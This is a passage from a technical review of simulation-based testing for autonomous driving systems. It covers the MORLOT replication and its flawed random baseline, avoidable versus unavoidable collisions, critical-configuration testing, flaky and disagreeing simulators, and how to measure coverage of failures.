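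They ran MORLOT, random testing and the evolutionary algorithms MOSA and FITEST ten times on each road, with four hours per run. A run's score was the share of the six requirements for which it found at least one violation. MORLOT scored significantly higher than random testing on all three roads, with effect sizes of 0.91, 0.99 and 0.94. An effect size of 0.91 means that a randomly chosen MORLOT run has a 91% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen run of random testing, if ties count as half. MOSA and FITEST did no better than random testing, and MOSA did significantly worse on the right turn.

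The table adds up the three roads and gives the number of searches, out of 30, that broke each requirement.

| Requirement | Random | MORLOT |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 9 | 15 |
| Avoid other vehicles | 0 | 22 |
| Avoid pedestrians | 16 | 27 |
| Avoid fixed objects | 0 | 0 |
| Arrive in time | 17 | 12 |
| Obey traffic lights | 0 | 8 |

The largest gap is in collisions with the vehicle in front. Ul Haq and colleagues concluded that only MORLOT could control that vehicle well enough to cause them. In one of its tests, that vehicle stopped abruptly and then slowly left the camera's view, and TransFuser drove into it. It looks suspicious that random testing caused none of these collisions, because it had 120 hours and could use the same 17 actions.

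### How the random baseline lost its collisions

The test software could detect a collision from CARLA's sensors, which register one when the boxes around two objects touch, or by calculating the distance between the objects. A setting called "RL", which the instructions did not originally mention, determined which method applied. It was on by default. With it on, MORLOT read the sensors' records after every step, but the software judged random tests by distance alone. Random testing used the sensors only when the setting was off.

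The distance calculation missed most collisions. It used the centres of the boxes, so at some angles the result was still slightly above zero after the two objects had touched. The test oracle counted a collision only when the distance was zero or less. MORLOT did not have this problem because its code corrected the distance whenever a sensor registered a violation.

Giamattei and colleagues ran MORLOT and both versions of random testing 20 times each on every road. Each run again lasted four hours, for a total of 720 hours of computing. The table gives the mean number of violations per run.

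| Road | MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, distance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With distance only, the original gap reappeared, and random testing never broke more than two of the six requirements. With the sensors, both methods broke two to four. Their coverage did not differ significantly on any road, and MORLOT was not significantly faster. On the left turn, the sensors raised the mean number of vehicle collisions in random testing from 0 to 9.2, compared with 9.6 for MORLOT.

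MORLOT found 6.5% more violations on the left turn. The difference was not significant, but a small advantage could still be real. It would be far smaller than the original advantage on the same road, which had an effect size of 0.99.

The comparison with evolutionary search is also doubtful now. Giamattei and colleagues did not rerun MOSA or FITEST. In the original experiment, neither algorithm recorded a vehicle collision or a red-light violation in any of its 30 searches. Random testing also recorded neither type of failure in the replication when it used distance alone, so the error may have affected all three baselines.

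Ul Haq and colleagues later added the setting to the instructions for their published code. They do not appear to have published any other reply. In May 2025, Giamattei and colleagues presented the replication at ICSE, the software engineering conference where MORLOT had appeared two years earlier.

### Why MORLOT learned so little

A Q-table is useful only if the agent revisits states. According to the original paper, MORLOT divides the road into a 10 × 10 grid and rounds speeds and accelerations to one decimal place. Giamattei and colleagues found that the code instead joined the unrounded values of all 19 variables into one label. Cars at 8.314 m/s and 8.315 m/s were therefore in different states, even if everything else was the same. The table grew by almost one row per step, so the agent was nearly always in a new state, for which it had learned nothing.

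The rounding in the paper might not have been enough either. With 100 grid cells and 100 forward speeds possible for each of the two cars, the cars alone have 100 million combinations, before counting accelerations, the pedestrian or the weather. A four-hour search can run about 48 simulations of at most 2,500 steps each, or at most about 120,000 steps in total. Most combinations would never occur, but the agent would still seldom encounter the same one twice.

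Ul Haq and colleagues argued correctly that poor rounding of states could not explain MORLOT's lead. The other methods did not use states, so poor rounding could only weaken MORLOT. The lead came from an error in measuring the baseline.

The second problem was the rule for choosing a requirement. Scaling the distances from 0 to 1 was supposed to give the requirements equal influence, but their mean rewards differed widely in the replication:

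| Requirement | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| Avoid other vehicles | 12.1 |
| Avoid pedestrians | 9.0 |
| Avoid fixed objects | 6.8 |
| Stay in lane | 1.7 |
| Arrive in time | 0.8 |

On the straight road, MORLOT usually caused collisions with the other vehicle and the pedestrian first, then removed those requirements from its targets. The highest remaining reward was for getting close to fixed objects, but the ego vehicle never hit one in any search. The agent therefore spent the rest of its time on a requirement it failed to break, which is the kind of waste MORLOT's rule was meant to prevent.

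The reward for late arrival had a different fault. It was highest at the start and fell as the car advanced, almost regardless of what the agent did, so it gave the agent little information about which actions delayed the car.

### A neural network and one requirement

Giamattei and colleagues then tried to give reinforcement learning a better chance. They reduced the task to one requirement, avoiding the vehicle in front, and replaced the table with a DQN. They compared the DQN with Q-learning and random testing, using the sensors for all three, and again ran 20 four-hour searches per road.

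DQN caused about twice as many collisions as the other methods on the straight road and the right turn, but significantly fewer on the left turn. Random testing averaged about one collision per search on the straight road, less than one on the right turn and eleven on the left turn.

Tabular Q-learning performed no better than random testing on any road, even with only one requirement. It chose all 17 actions about equally often, as random testing does. The waste on fixed objects therefore cannot fully explain MORLOT's result. States almost never recurred, which was probably enough to prevent learning.

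During the first 50 minutes, when most of its actions were still random, DQN found collisions at the same rate as the other methods. On the straight road, it then caused its first collision about an hour earlier than they did, on average.

### Getting closer without colliding

The left-turn scenario exposed a weakness in the reward that Giamattei and colleagues reused from MORLOT. This reward, 1/d, increases as the distance d between the two cars shrinks. DQN brought the cars closer together over time, but this did not lead to more collisions.

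The discount factor helps explain why. An agent that keeps d at 0.05 receives a reward of 20 at every step. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.9, that is worth 20 / (1 − 0.9) = 200 in total. The bonus for a guaranteed collision n steps from now is worth 1,000,000 × 0.9ⁿ, which is less than 200 once n reaches 81, or about four seconds at twenty steps per second. If a collision takes longer than this to set up, the agent can gain more by staying close. The agent also has no experience of the bonus until it has caused a collision.

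In most collisions in these tests, the car in front hit an obstacle beside the road and stopped with its rear still in the ego vehicle's lane, and TransFuser drove into it. On the straight road and the right turn, DQN learned to steer the car in front into obstacles on the right. This brought that car closer to the ego vehicle and caused collisions, which raised both parts of the reward.

On the left turn, the nearest obstacle was directly ahead, at the start of the bend. Random steering to the left and right largely cancelled out, so the car drove almost straight into it. DQN kept steering toward the ego vehicle, so it missed the obstacle that made random testing effective.

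The remaining collisions occurred when the car in front braked and stopped partly in the lane. So the collisions on all three roads happened because TransFuser could not avoid a car that was partly blocking its way. DQN had higher counts because it triggered this weakness more often, which is not evidence that it found more faults.

### Nine comparisons on three roads

In a March 2024 version of the study, Giamattei and colleagues tested DQN only on the vehicle in front. The published version added lane keeping and pedestrians, which took another 960 hours. The table shows which method found significantly more violations.

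| Requirement | Straight | Left turn | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the vehicle in front | DQN | Random | DQN |
| Stay in lane | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Avoid the pedestrian | Random | Neither | Random |

DQN did better than random testing in two comparisons and worse in three. Giamattei and colleagues nevertheless saw a pattern of DQN doing better where random testing seldom succeeded. For lane keeping on the straight road, DQN found a violation in three of 20 searches and random testing in one. On the right turn, the numbers were two and zero. DQN was also ahead for pedestrians on the left turn, where the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The team estimated that a reliable answer for that case would take about 140 repetitions per method.

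The pattern makes sense, because a method that already finds many failures by chance leaves little for an agent to improve. But most of the differences that support the pattern were not statistically significant, and Giamattei and colleagues noticed it after seeing the results. An experiment on new roads would test it better.

The experiments are strong evidence against MORLOT's reported advantage, because that claim came from the same system, roads and time limit, but they are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. They used a single driving system on three roads, with one other car and one pedestrian. For the vehicle in front, a different method won on one of the three roads. More repetitions on the same roads would reduce the effect of chance on each road, but would not show how much the result varies from road to road.

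A different driving system could change the result in either direction. Ul Haq and colleagues left out most of the other systems on the leaderboard because those systems broke many requirements even under random testing. If random testing generally finds more failures in weaker systems, a trained agent would have little advantage over it on the excluded systems and more on a system that drives better than TransFuser.

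### Other trials against random testing

Giamattei and colleagues suggested describing positions relative to the ego vehicle and giving the agent larger actions, such as a complete lane change. *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning*, by Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella, used such actions in a much simpler setting, the two-dimensional simulator HighwayEnv. A DQN agent drove the car in front of the ego vehicle on a two-lane motorway and chose one of five manoeuvres every second. Biagiola and Tonella had also worked on the replication.

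The agent earned rewards for driving well and for being close to the ego vehicle. If it collided with the ego vehicle, it received a bonus of about a tenth of certain rewards it had already collected in the run. Doreste and colleagues chose a proportional bonus because very large, rare rewards can disrupt training. In both the trained-agent and random tests, the simulator registered a collision whenever the outlines of the two cars overlapped.

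Doreste and colleagues trained ten agents separately. The agents caused a collision in 95% of test runs, compared with 39% for random actions, and even the weakest agent caused one in 90% of runs. This clear advantage cannot be due to the measurement error in the MORLOT experiment.

Each agent first needed 2,000 training runs, which the comparison leaves out. If collisions during training count for nothing, the agent overtakes random testing after N runs in total, where

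0.95 × (N − 2,000) = 0.39 × N,

or about 3,400 runs. In a fast simulator this is a small cost. At five minutes per run, as in the MORLOT experiment, the training alone would take a week.

Humeniuk and colleagues compared methods on two driving systems from the study by Doreste and colleagues. Each method had 4,000 evaluations in HighwayEnv, including any used for training. They counted only distinct collisions in which the other car had left the ego vehicle enough room to react. A genetic algorithm that fixed all the other car's actions in advance found more of these collisions than random testing. It also found more than the reinforcement learning agent of Doreste and colleagues, probably because that agent was rewarded for unavoidable collisions as well as avoidable ones. An agent that received a bonus only for avoidable collisions found more than the genetic algorithm on both systems.

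## When a failure found in simulation counts as a defect

Unlike Humeniuk and colleagues, many researchers who compare search methods count every collision, avoidable or not, and some count near misses as well. A failed run supports the conclusion that the driving system has a defect only if four premises hold:

- **Avoidability:** a sound driving system would have avoided the collision.
- **Realism:** the situation could occur in the operational design domain.
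- **Repeatability:** the test fails again when the tester reruns it.
- **Fidelity:** a real car would have behaved as the simulated one did.

If one of them is false, engineers may spend days looking for a fault that does not exist. A search makes this more likely because it favours extreme tests and its fitness function usually measures none of the four.

### A collision that braking could not prevent

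A car is travelling at 15 m/s. Its emergency-braking system has no fault, starts to brake 0.5 seconds after a pedestrian appears, and slows the car at 8 m/s². The car needs

15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 8) = 21.6 metres

to stop. If the pedestrian appears 15 metres ahead, the car has 7.5 metres left when the brakes act, and it hits the pedestrian at

√(15² − 2 × 8 × 7.5) = 10.2 m/s.

In the OpenSBT walk-through, a slower system took 0.9 seconds to react to a pedestrian 25 metres away and hit the pedestrian at 6.4 m/s. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, the car would have stopped 3.4 metres short, so this collision does point to a weakness. The search still ranks the 10.2 m/s collision above it, because both have a distance of zero and that one has a higher speed.

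A tester can still use the unavoidable collision to check the braking. Without braking, the vehicle would have hit the pedestrian at 15 m/s, and braking should have removed about half of that impact energy.

Whether the collision was avoidable also depends on what the system controls. If the system only provides emergency braking, the driver chooses the speed, and the system could not have avoided the collision. A fully automated car controls its own speed and could have slowed down beside a parked van, as a careful driver might have. At 12 m/s (43 km/h), the same car would have stopped in exactly 15 metres. The tester can calculate the stopping distance but has to judge how cautiously the car should have approached.

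### Searching only for avoidable collisions

The simplest filter is a formula applied after the run. Ghazal and colleagues examine the last two seconds before each collision. They count it as avoidable if, at any sampled moment, the ego vehicle had at least five metres of free space to the side, or if the clear distance ahead was greater than

v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres,

which is 18.8 metres at 15 m/s. The formula allows no time to react. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and the same braking rate, the car would need 24.8 metres. Taken literally, the rule would even pass the pedestrian who appeared 15 metres ahead. That collision happens 1.1 seconds after the pedestrian appears, so the two-second window includes moments when the road ahead was still clear. Ghazal and colleagues themselves treat the result only as weak evidence of a correctable fault.

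Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, searched for a collision together with a different configuration of the same driving system that gets through the scenario safely. Suppose a planner normally limits braking to 4 m/s² for comfort. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, the car hits the pedestrian 25 metres away at 9.2 m/s. If the search raises the limit to 8 m/s², the car stops in time, and the engineer has an avoidable collision and a first idea for a repair. No braking limit up to 8 m/s² would prevent a collision with the pedestrian at 15 metres, so the search would drop that test.

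This check can miss real defects. If no configuration of the system avoids a collision, a better-designed system still might. A change that prevents one collision may cause another, for instance when a car is following closely behind. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) lists a follow-up by the same researchers on preventing several avoidable collisions at once.

### How many reported accidents were the tested car's fault?

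*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Li, Sifakis, Yan and Zhang, uses "false rejection" for a failure on a test that the vehicle could not have handled. The paper collects earlier studies in which researchers determined who caused the accidents.

| How the traffic was generated | Accidents | Not attributable to the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting positions, constant speeds | 1,109 | 100% |
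| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 78.6% |
| DriveFuzz, another fuzzing tool | 31 | 32.3% |
| CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark | 104 | 24.0% |
| Vehicles trained by reinforcement learning | 256–290 | 5.9–36.7% |

The rows come from different driving systems and different judges, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. They show that a raw count of accidents can be wrong by a factor of four or more. Random traffic had the worst result, so comparing a search with a random baseline does not remove the problem.

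Fault is also different from avoidability. A driver who runs a stop sign is at fault, but the ego vehicle may still have time to brake. Li and colleagues assume that other road users obey the rules, so they would not count a resulting crash against the ego vehicle. That standard is too lenient for a car that will meet people who run stop signs. UN Regulation No. 157 bases its limit for cut-ins on the time to collision, regardless of who was to blame.

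The opposite error is false acceptance, where a system passes a test that did not require it to react. Suppose the ego vehicle and another car approach a merge at the same speed, and they can collide only if both are within five metres of the merge point at once. If one starts 60 metres away and the other 80, they will not collide even if the ego vehicle ignores the other car. A pass is evidence that the system reacted correctly only if a car that kept its speed would have failed.

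### Computing the hardest manageable case

Critical-configuration testing is designed to avoid both errors by calculating the limits of a test before running it. The same team developed the method in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024). It covers situations in which the ego vehicle must give way to one other car, such as when merging, changing lanes or crossing a junction. The other car obeys the rules and does not have to react to the ego vehicle.

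The hardest version has the other car arriving at the speed limit and a stationary car blocking the road beyond the conflict point, where the two paths meet. The ego vehicle can wait or go first. Waiting is safe if it can stop before the conflict point. Going first is safe if two conditions hold:

time to reach the conflict point × speed limit ≤ arriving car's distance

braking distance from the speed reached there ≤ stationary car's distance

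For example, an ego vehicle 14 metres before a merge is travelling at 5 m/s. It can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 8 m/s², and the speed limit on the main road is 15 m/s. Ignoring delays and vehicle lengths, it reaches the merge after 2 seconds at 9 m/s and then needs 5.1 metres to stop. A car arriving on the main road at the speed limit covers 30 metres in those 2 seconds. In the hardest case where the ego vehicle can still go first, the arriving car is therefore 30 metres from the merge and a stationary car is 5.1 metres beyond it.

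| Arriving car's distance | What a sound system can do |
|---|---|
| Under 30 m | Wait |
| 30–42 m | Accelerate and go first, or wait |
| Over 42 m | Go first without changing speed |

Above 42 metres, a car that could not detect other traffic would also get there first, so a pass shows very little. Below that, any collision is the ego vehicle's fault, because it could always have waited. It needs 1.6 metres to stop from 5 m/s and has 14 metres in which to do so.

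The tester has to know how hard the vehicle brakes and accelerates. Measurements of both contain errors, so Li and colleagues use the calculated case as a guide and run tests around it. The method also handles only one conflict at a time, while a search can vary all the traffic at a junction. Practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* considered the method highly valuable, because driving systems differ most clearly near the limit of what is safe.

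### Passing a hard test and failing an easier one

Testers often assume a system that passes a hard test would also pass easier ones. Li and colleagues call a system with this property rational. If a rational system accelerates and merges safely when the arriving car is 30 metres away, it should also merge safely when the car is 36 metres away.

They tested eight systems in four kinds of conflict: merging, changing lanes, and crossing junctions with yield signs or traffic lights. The most common failure they found was going when the system should have waited, in cases near the point where waiting becomes unnecessary. The table gives the share of test cases with this failure at junctions with yield signs. The last column gives the share in which a system failed although it had passed a harder version of the same case.

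| System | Design | Wrong decision to go | Failed an easier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Modular | 55.4% | 3.9% (lane change) |
| Autoware | Modular | 61.2% | None |
| CARLA's autopilot | Modular | 47.5% | None |
| LGSVL's autopilot | Modular | 58.1% | None |
| InterFuser | End-to-end | 65.5% | 1.7% (merge), 3.8% (lane change) |
| MILE | End-to-end | 60.3% | 7.3% (traffic lights) |
| TransFuser | End-to-end | 71.5% | 4.2% (merge) |
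| LMDrive | End-to-end | Failed from both starting states | 4.9% (merge) |

The tests use the least favourable traffic that the rules allow, so the high percentages for yield signs are not crash rates for ordinary driving. But a sound driving system could have waited in every test, so the failures are much better evidence of a defect than most collisions found by a search.

Five of the eight systems were not rational, including all four end-to-end ones. LMDrive, for example, merged ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point. When the researchers added a second car 10 metres behind the first, LMDrive waited for both to pass, although the second car did not affect whether it was safe to go. In earlier experiments, the team had found systems that passed a test but failed when the researchers rotated the same arrangement of vehicles on the map. Apollo also had the reverse problem in 12.7%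 of merging tests, where it waited although it had shown that it could merge safely in a harder case.

Li and colleagues argue that irrational failures make testing on critical scenarios completely ineffective. That goes too far for failure rates between 1.7% and 7.3%, since a pass on a hard test still predicts most of the easier results. Their argument is stronger against safety claims. They put the required reliability of a driving system at about one failure in 100 million hours, and an inference that is wrong in one case out of fifty cannot support a claim like that.

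A failure still counts as a defect when the system lacks rationality. If a system passes at 30 metres but crashes at 36, it has a defect at 36 metres, and the pass at 30 metres is weaker evidence of safety.

### Starting the same manoeuvre halfway through

Determinacy is a similar assumption about time. Suppose a car brakes safely from 30 m/s and passes through 27.5 m/s with a certain distance left. If a new test started the car at that point and speed, a determinate system would also stop it in that distance.

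A car that brakes at a constant rate needs the same distance to stop from 27.5 m/s whether it starts at that speed or has slowed to it from 30 m/s. At 8 m/s², it needs 56.3 metres to stop from 30 m/s, of which it uses 9.0 to slow to 27.5 m/s and 47.3 to stop from there. Apollo and Autoware did not behave this way. Apollo needed 26.0 metres more to stop when it started at 27.5 m/s than when it had slowed to that speed from 30 m/s, and Autoware needed 22.1 metres more.

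Of the eight systems, only LGSVL's autopilot braked determinately, and none accelerated determinately. In one test, CARLA's autopilot approached a junction at 5 m/s, accelerated, and crossed safely ahead of another car. After 2.7 metres it was travelling at 6.3 m/s and the other car was 20.75 metres from the conflict point. When the researchers started a new test in exactly that state, the autopilot accelerated more gently and the cars collided.

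Part of this may come from the way a simulation starts. A driving system that has been braking for a second has a record of recent positions and commands, while one placed on the road at 27.5 m/s has none. Real cars do not begin a journey at that speed, so a test that starts this way can fail for a reason that would never arise on the road. The tester should therefore let the system drive for a few seconds before the dangerous part begins. If the difference persists after that, it is a property of the driving system.

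### The same problems in supplied scenarios

Most of these findings apply to scenario-based testing too. False rejection is probably less common there, because recorded drivers usually avoided the collision, which shows that it was avoidable. Accident reports are an exception, because they don't establish that the car could have avoided the crash. An engineer who reconstructs a gap two metres too short may also make an avoidable crash unavoidable in simulation.

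False acceptance is likely to be more common in tests drawn from recorded traffic than in a search, because most of that traffic is harmless and a system can pass thousands of distant cut-ins without having to react. Li and colleagues make the same objection to safety figures based on incidents per mile, which do not show how many conflicts the car met.

Scenario-based testers also rely on rationality whenever they use one test to represent many, such as when they divide a range into classes and run one value from each, or test only at the boundary that a regulation sets. If a system is irrational, passing at the boundary does not show that it would pass the easier cases. Determinacy matters because recorded scenes often begin in the middle of a manoeuvre, and starting the clip one second earlier may change the verdict.

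### Adding realism to the search

An avoidable collision can still depend on behaviour that never occurs on the road. The practitioners in *From Research to Practice* doubted the realism of scenarios from two reinforcement-learning tools, MORLOT and MOEQT, and generally preferred methods that learn from recorded traffic.

*On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents OSG, a tool that lets the tester choose how realistic or dangerous the scenarios should be. It starts from a logical scenario, such as a cut-in, and extracts every matching event from recorded traffic. A neural network then learns how often combinations of values occur, such as a short gap at high speed. The network transforms the recorded values step by step so that they follow a standard bell curve. Because each step is reversible, it can calculate a likelihood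 for any new combination, which Yan and colleagues use as a measure of naturalness.

The measure of danger is a bonus for collisions minus the smallest time to collision. OSG scales danger (A) and naturalness (N) to between 0 and 1, and searches for scenarios with a high value of

G = (A^(ω²) + N^((1 − ω)²))^k, where k = e^(ω(1 − ω)).

The tester sets ω. When ω is 0, only naturalness affects the ranking, and when it is 1, only danger does. The outer exponent k is the same for every test in a search, so it does not change the ranking.

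At ω = 0.5, both terms become fourth roots, which favours scenarios that are reasonably good on both measures. A dangerous but very unnatural scenario with A = 0.9 and N = 0.01 scores 0.97 + 0.32 = 1.29 before the outer exponent. A scenario with 0.4 on both scores 0.80 + 0.80 = 1.60 and ranks higher, although it would rank lower on a plain sum of A and N (0.80 against 0.91).

Yan and colleagues tested five driving systems in six situations that often precede real crashes. The table gives the share of generated scenarios that ended in an accident.

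| ω | Apollo | InterFuser | All five systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (most natural) | 4.0% | 11.7% | 7.0% |
| 0.3 | 20.9% | 33.6% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 25.5% | 43.6% | 29.3% |
| 0.7 | 32.8% | 45.7% | 34.1% |
| 1 (most dangerous) | 37.9% | 56.0% | 41.7% |

The setting clearly works as a control, but the comparison with BehAVExplor, an earlier search tool, is harder to interpret. BehAVExplor caused accidents in 14.1% of its scenarios, and OSG averaged 27.2% across the five settings, or 93% more. The settings meant to produce dangerous scenarios raise that average. At its most natural setting, OSG caused half as many accidents as BehAVExplor.

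Two of OSG's scenarios show that a less dangerous setting can be more useful. At the highest risk level, a car in the ego vehicle's blind spot swerved straight into it, and no system could have reacted in time. At a medium level, a car slowly edged a little over the lane marking and stopped, and InterFuser drove into it. A driver could easily have avoided the second collision, so it is much better evidence of a defect.

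The likelihood measures how probable one cut-in is relative to other cut-ins, not how often cut-ins happen, so an accident rate of 7% in the most natural scenarios does not mean that the systems would crash in 7% of real encounters. Like other estimates from recorded traffic, the likelihood is least reliable for rare events. A low value may mean that a manoeuvre is impossible, or only that nobody performed it during recording. The motorway data came from the United States, and Yan and colleagues recommend training on local traffic because driving differs between regions.

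They also combined results from all five risk levels into a safety score, in which Apollo got 85.06 out of 100 and Highway Agent, a simple rule-based driver, got 61.65. On the most natural scenarios alone, Highway Agent scored higher, 86.21 to 84.35. Yet Highway Agent had fewer accidents than Apollo at every setting except the most natural one. The score also includes near misses, and the two systems ran in different simulators, so the score is weak evidence about which system is safer.

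### Tests that change their result

A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails even though nobody has changed it. In principle, a simulator with fixed random seeds should repeat a run exactly. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists reasons why it may not: physics calculations, camera image rendering, and parallel programs that finish in a different order each time.

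In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) studied two widely used open-source simulators with five test set-ups. They found that flaky results were common and could significantly change the outcome of randomised search algorithms. They also investigated whether a trained classifier could identify flaky tests with fewer reruns.

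Estimates of how many tests are flaky differ widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1–5% were flaky, depending on how a failure was defined. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which about a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky, for reasons including bugs and the rendering engine. Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn also examined the problem in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (2025).

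Even a low rate of accidental failures can produce a misleading list of failures. Suppose the simulator's timing makes each of 1,000 harmless tests fail in 5% of runs. Running every test once produces about 50 failures, and when those 50 tests are run again, two or three fail a second time. Accidental failures affect a search more than random testing, because the search uses them as parents for new tests and runs more simulations of similar scenarios.

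A single rerun can also hide a real problem. If a car hits the pedestrian in 30% of identical runs, a tester who reruns the failure once and discards it if it does not repeat will discard it 70% of the time. Five reruns would have an 83% chance of producing at least one more collision. Such a car is plainly dangerous, so a failure should not be dismissed just because it is inconsistent. Whether it counts as a defect depends on where the variation comes from.

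*SensoDat* (2024), a collection of simulated sensor data, warns that test code can make a test flaky even when the driving system has no bug. An engineer can often find the source of the variation by comparing the records of a passing and a failing run. It began in the simulator if the sensor data differ before the driving commands do, and in the driving system if the commands differ even though the system received identical data.

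### When two simulators disagree

A failure that repeats perfectly in one simulator may still come from a flaw in that simulator. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) ran the same tests of a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators, Prescan and Pro-SiVIC, and got inconsistent results on when the system violated its safety requirements.

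Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, used such disagreements to filter failures. Their method, digital siblings, runs every test in two general-purpose simulators and reports a failure only if the test fails in both. They wanted to know whether this would predict failures in a digital twin, a detailed simulator built to copy one particular vehicle, in this case a one-sixteenth-scale radio-controlled car.

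The system under test was designed to keep a car in its lane. A search generated 10,260 roads in two simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, and each simulator also ran the other's roads. The researchers grouped the roads by number of bends and sharpest curve, and calculated the share of failures in each group for each simulator. They then multiplied the two shares to combine the results. On one group of roads with three bends, the car never failed in BeamNG but did fail in Udacity. The product for that group was zero, which matched the digital twin, where the car had no failures on those roads.

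The table shows how well the share of failures in each simulator correlated with the share in the digital twin, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Biagiola and colleagues tested three neural networks, each trained once on ordinary simulator images and once on images altered to look like photographs.

| Network | Images | BeamNG | Udacity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2 | Simulated | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
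| Chauffeur | Simulated | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Epoch | Simulated | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Dave-2 | Photo-like | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Chauffeur | Photo-like | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Epoch | Photo-like | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The combination had the highest correlation in four of the six cases, but its lead over the better simulator was small. Its main benefit is that testers don't have to know in advance which simulator is better. Even a correlation of 0.71 accounts for only about half of the variation in the twin's failures, and the correlation with photo-like images accounts for about a fifth. Requiring agreement also removes any real failure that only one simulator can reproduce. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* suggests that tests on which simulators agree should also be less flaky.

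SimFusion saves time by using agreement between a fast simulator and a detailed one. Before building it, Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both simulators. The verdicts matched in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini, a small version of Autoware, and in 62.3% for the motion planner FrenetiX.

Nearly all of these matches were passes. Only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both simulators. Between 6.5% and 25.4% of the failures in one simulator also occurred in the other, depending on the driving system and which simulator's failures were being checked. If the simulators had failed scenarios independently of each other, the published rates imply that their verdicts would have matched about 77% of the time for Autoware Mini and 67% for FrenetiX, so the actual agreement was no better than chance, or close to it.

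Sorokin and colleagues write that the fast simulator missed failures more often than it raised false alarms, but the rates in their footnote imply the reverse, so it is unclear which error was more common. A false alarm misdirects the search, and a missed failure leaves a dangerous test marked as passed.

SimFusion checks for false alarms by rerunning every reported failure in the detailed simulator. After this check, it still outperforms a search that uses only the detailed simulator, and it ran 31% fewer detailed simulations during the search. For Autoware Mini, each confirmed failure took 44 seconds of search time, or 62 seconds including the time for training data, spread over six searches. The surrogate-based search took 99 seconds per confirmed failure, including training.

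The classifier that predicts agreement was less reliable during the search than before it. For the braking scenario, its recall (the share of actual agreements it identified) fell from 97% to 72% in a small sample of tests. A missed agreement only adds time, because the test then runs in the detailed simulator. The reruns of passed tests exposed a more serious error, which is accepting a false pass from the fast simulator.

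All of these figures are based on the assumption that the detailed simulator is correct. The SimFusion experiments compared the simulators only with each other, although Autoware Mini also drives a Lexus at the University of Tartu and FrenetiX drives a Volkswagen van at the Technical University of Munich.

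## Finding failures and covering them

A list of test failures can give a misleading picture of the system even if every failure is avoidable, realistic and repeatable, and would also happen in a real car. A hundred failures may come from one fault, and a short list may mean either that the system is good or that the search covered only a small part of the search space.

### What a list of failures can measure

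Suppose an emergency-braking system has six faults. It detects pedestrians too late at high speed, and it also fails in low sun, on wet roads, at walking pace, and when pedestrians wear dark clothing or stop halfway across. Search A finds 100 failures, all from the high-speed fault, while search B finds five, one from each of the other faults.

| Measure | Meaning | Search A | Search B |
|---|---|---|---|
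| Number of failures | How many tests failed | 100 | 5 |
| Diversity | How much the failing tests differ from each other | Low | High |
| Coverage of the failure region | How much of the set of all failing tests lies near one that the search found | Good around one fault, none around five | Thin around five faults, none around one |
| Coverage of the operational design domain | How many of the intended roads, speeds and conditions the tests included, whether the car passed or failed | Not known from the failures | Not known from the failures |
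| Probability of failure | How often the system fails in real traffic | Not known from the failures | Not known from the failures |

Search B finds more faults, but repairing them may improve safety less. If late detection causes 40 collisions per million real crossings and each of the other faults causes one, repairing what search A found prevents 40 collisions, compared with five for search B.

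Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, make the same point with an old study of large IBM software systems. More than 60% of the faults in those systems were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing a hundred of them prevents only one failure every 50 years, while repairing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten over the same period.

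The diversity of failures is hard to measure because engineers don't know the causes until they have debugged them. Tools therefore compare something observable, such as the input values, and the choice of what to compare can affect the result. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati cite two studies that disagree. Ebadi and colleagues (2021) measured the average distance between input values and found that a genetic algorithm produced more diverse failures than random testing. Humeniuk and colleagues compared roads by the segments they share and found that random tests were more diverse than those of NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that searches for a Pareto front. The two studies also tested different systems, so the measure may not be the only reason they disagree.

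### Why a Pareto search may miss most failures

Sorokin, Safin and Nejati argue that no Pareto search is suited to covering the failure region, whichever algorithm carries it out. For a pedestrian test with two objectives, the smallest distance and the car's speed at that moment, the argument runs as follows:

1. The search optimises several fitness values at once and looks for the Pareto front.
2. The failure rule accepts a region of fitness values with as many dimensions as there are objectives. Here, a rule such as "closer than one metre and faster than 1 m/s" marks out an area.
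3. The front has at least one dimension fewer. At any given distance, only the fastest car can be on it, so the front is at most a curve.
4. The tests behind these values follow the same pattern, provided that no search variable or objective is redundant. With three search variables, the failing tests fill a volume, but the tests on the front lie on a surface or a curve.
5. A search that converges on the front therefore leaves most of the failure region untested.

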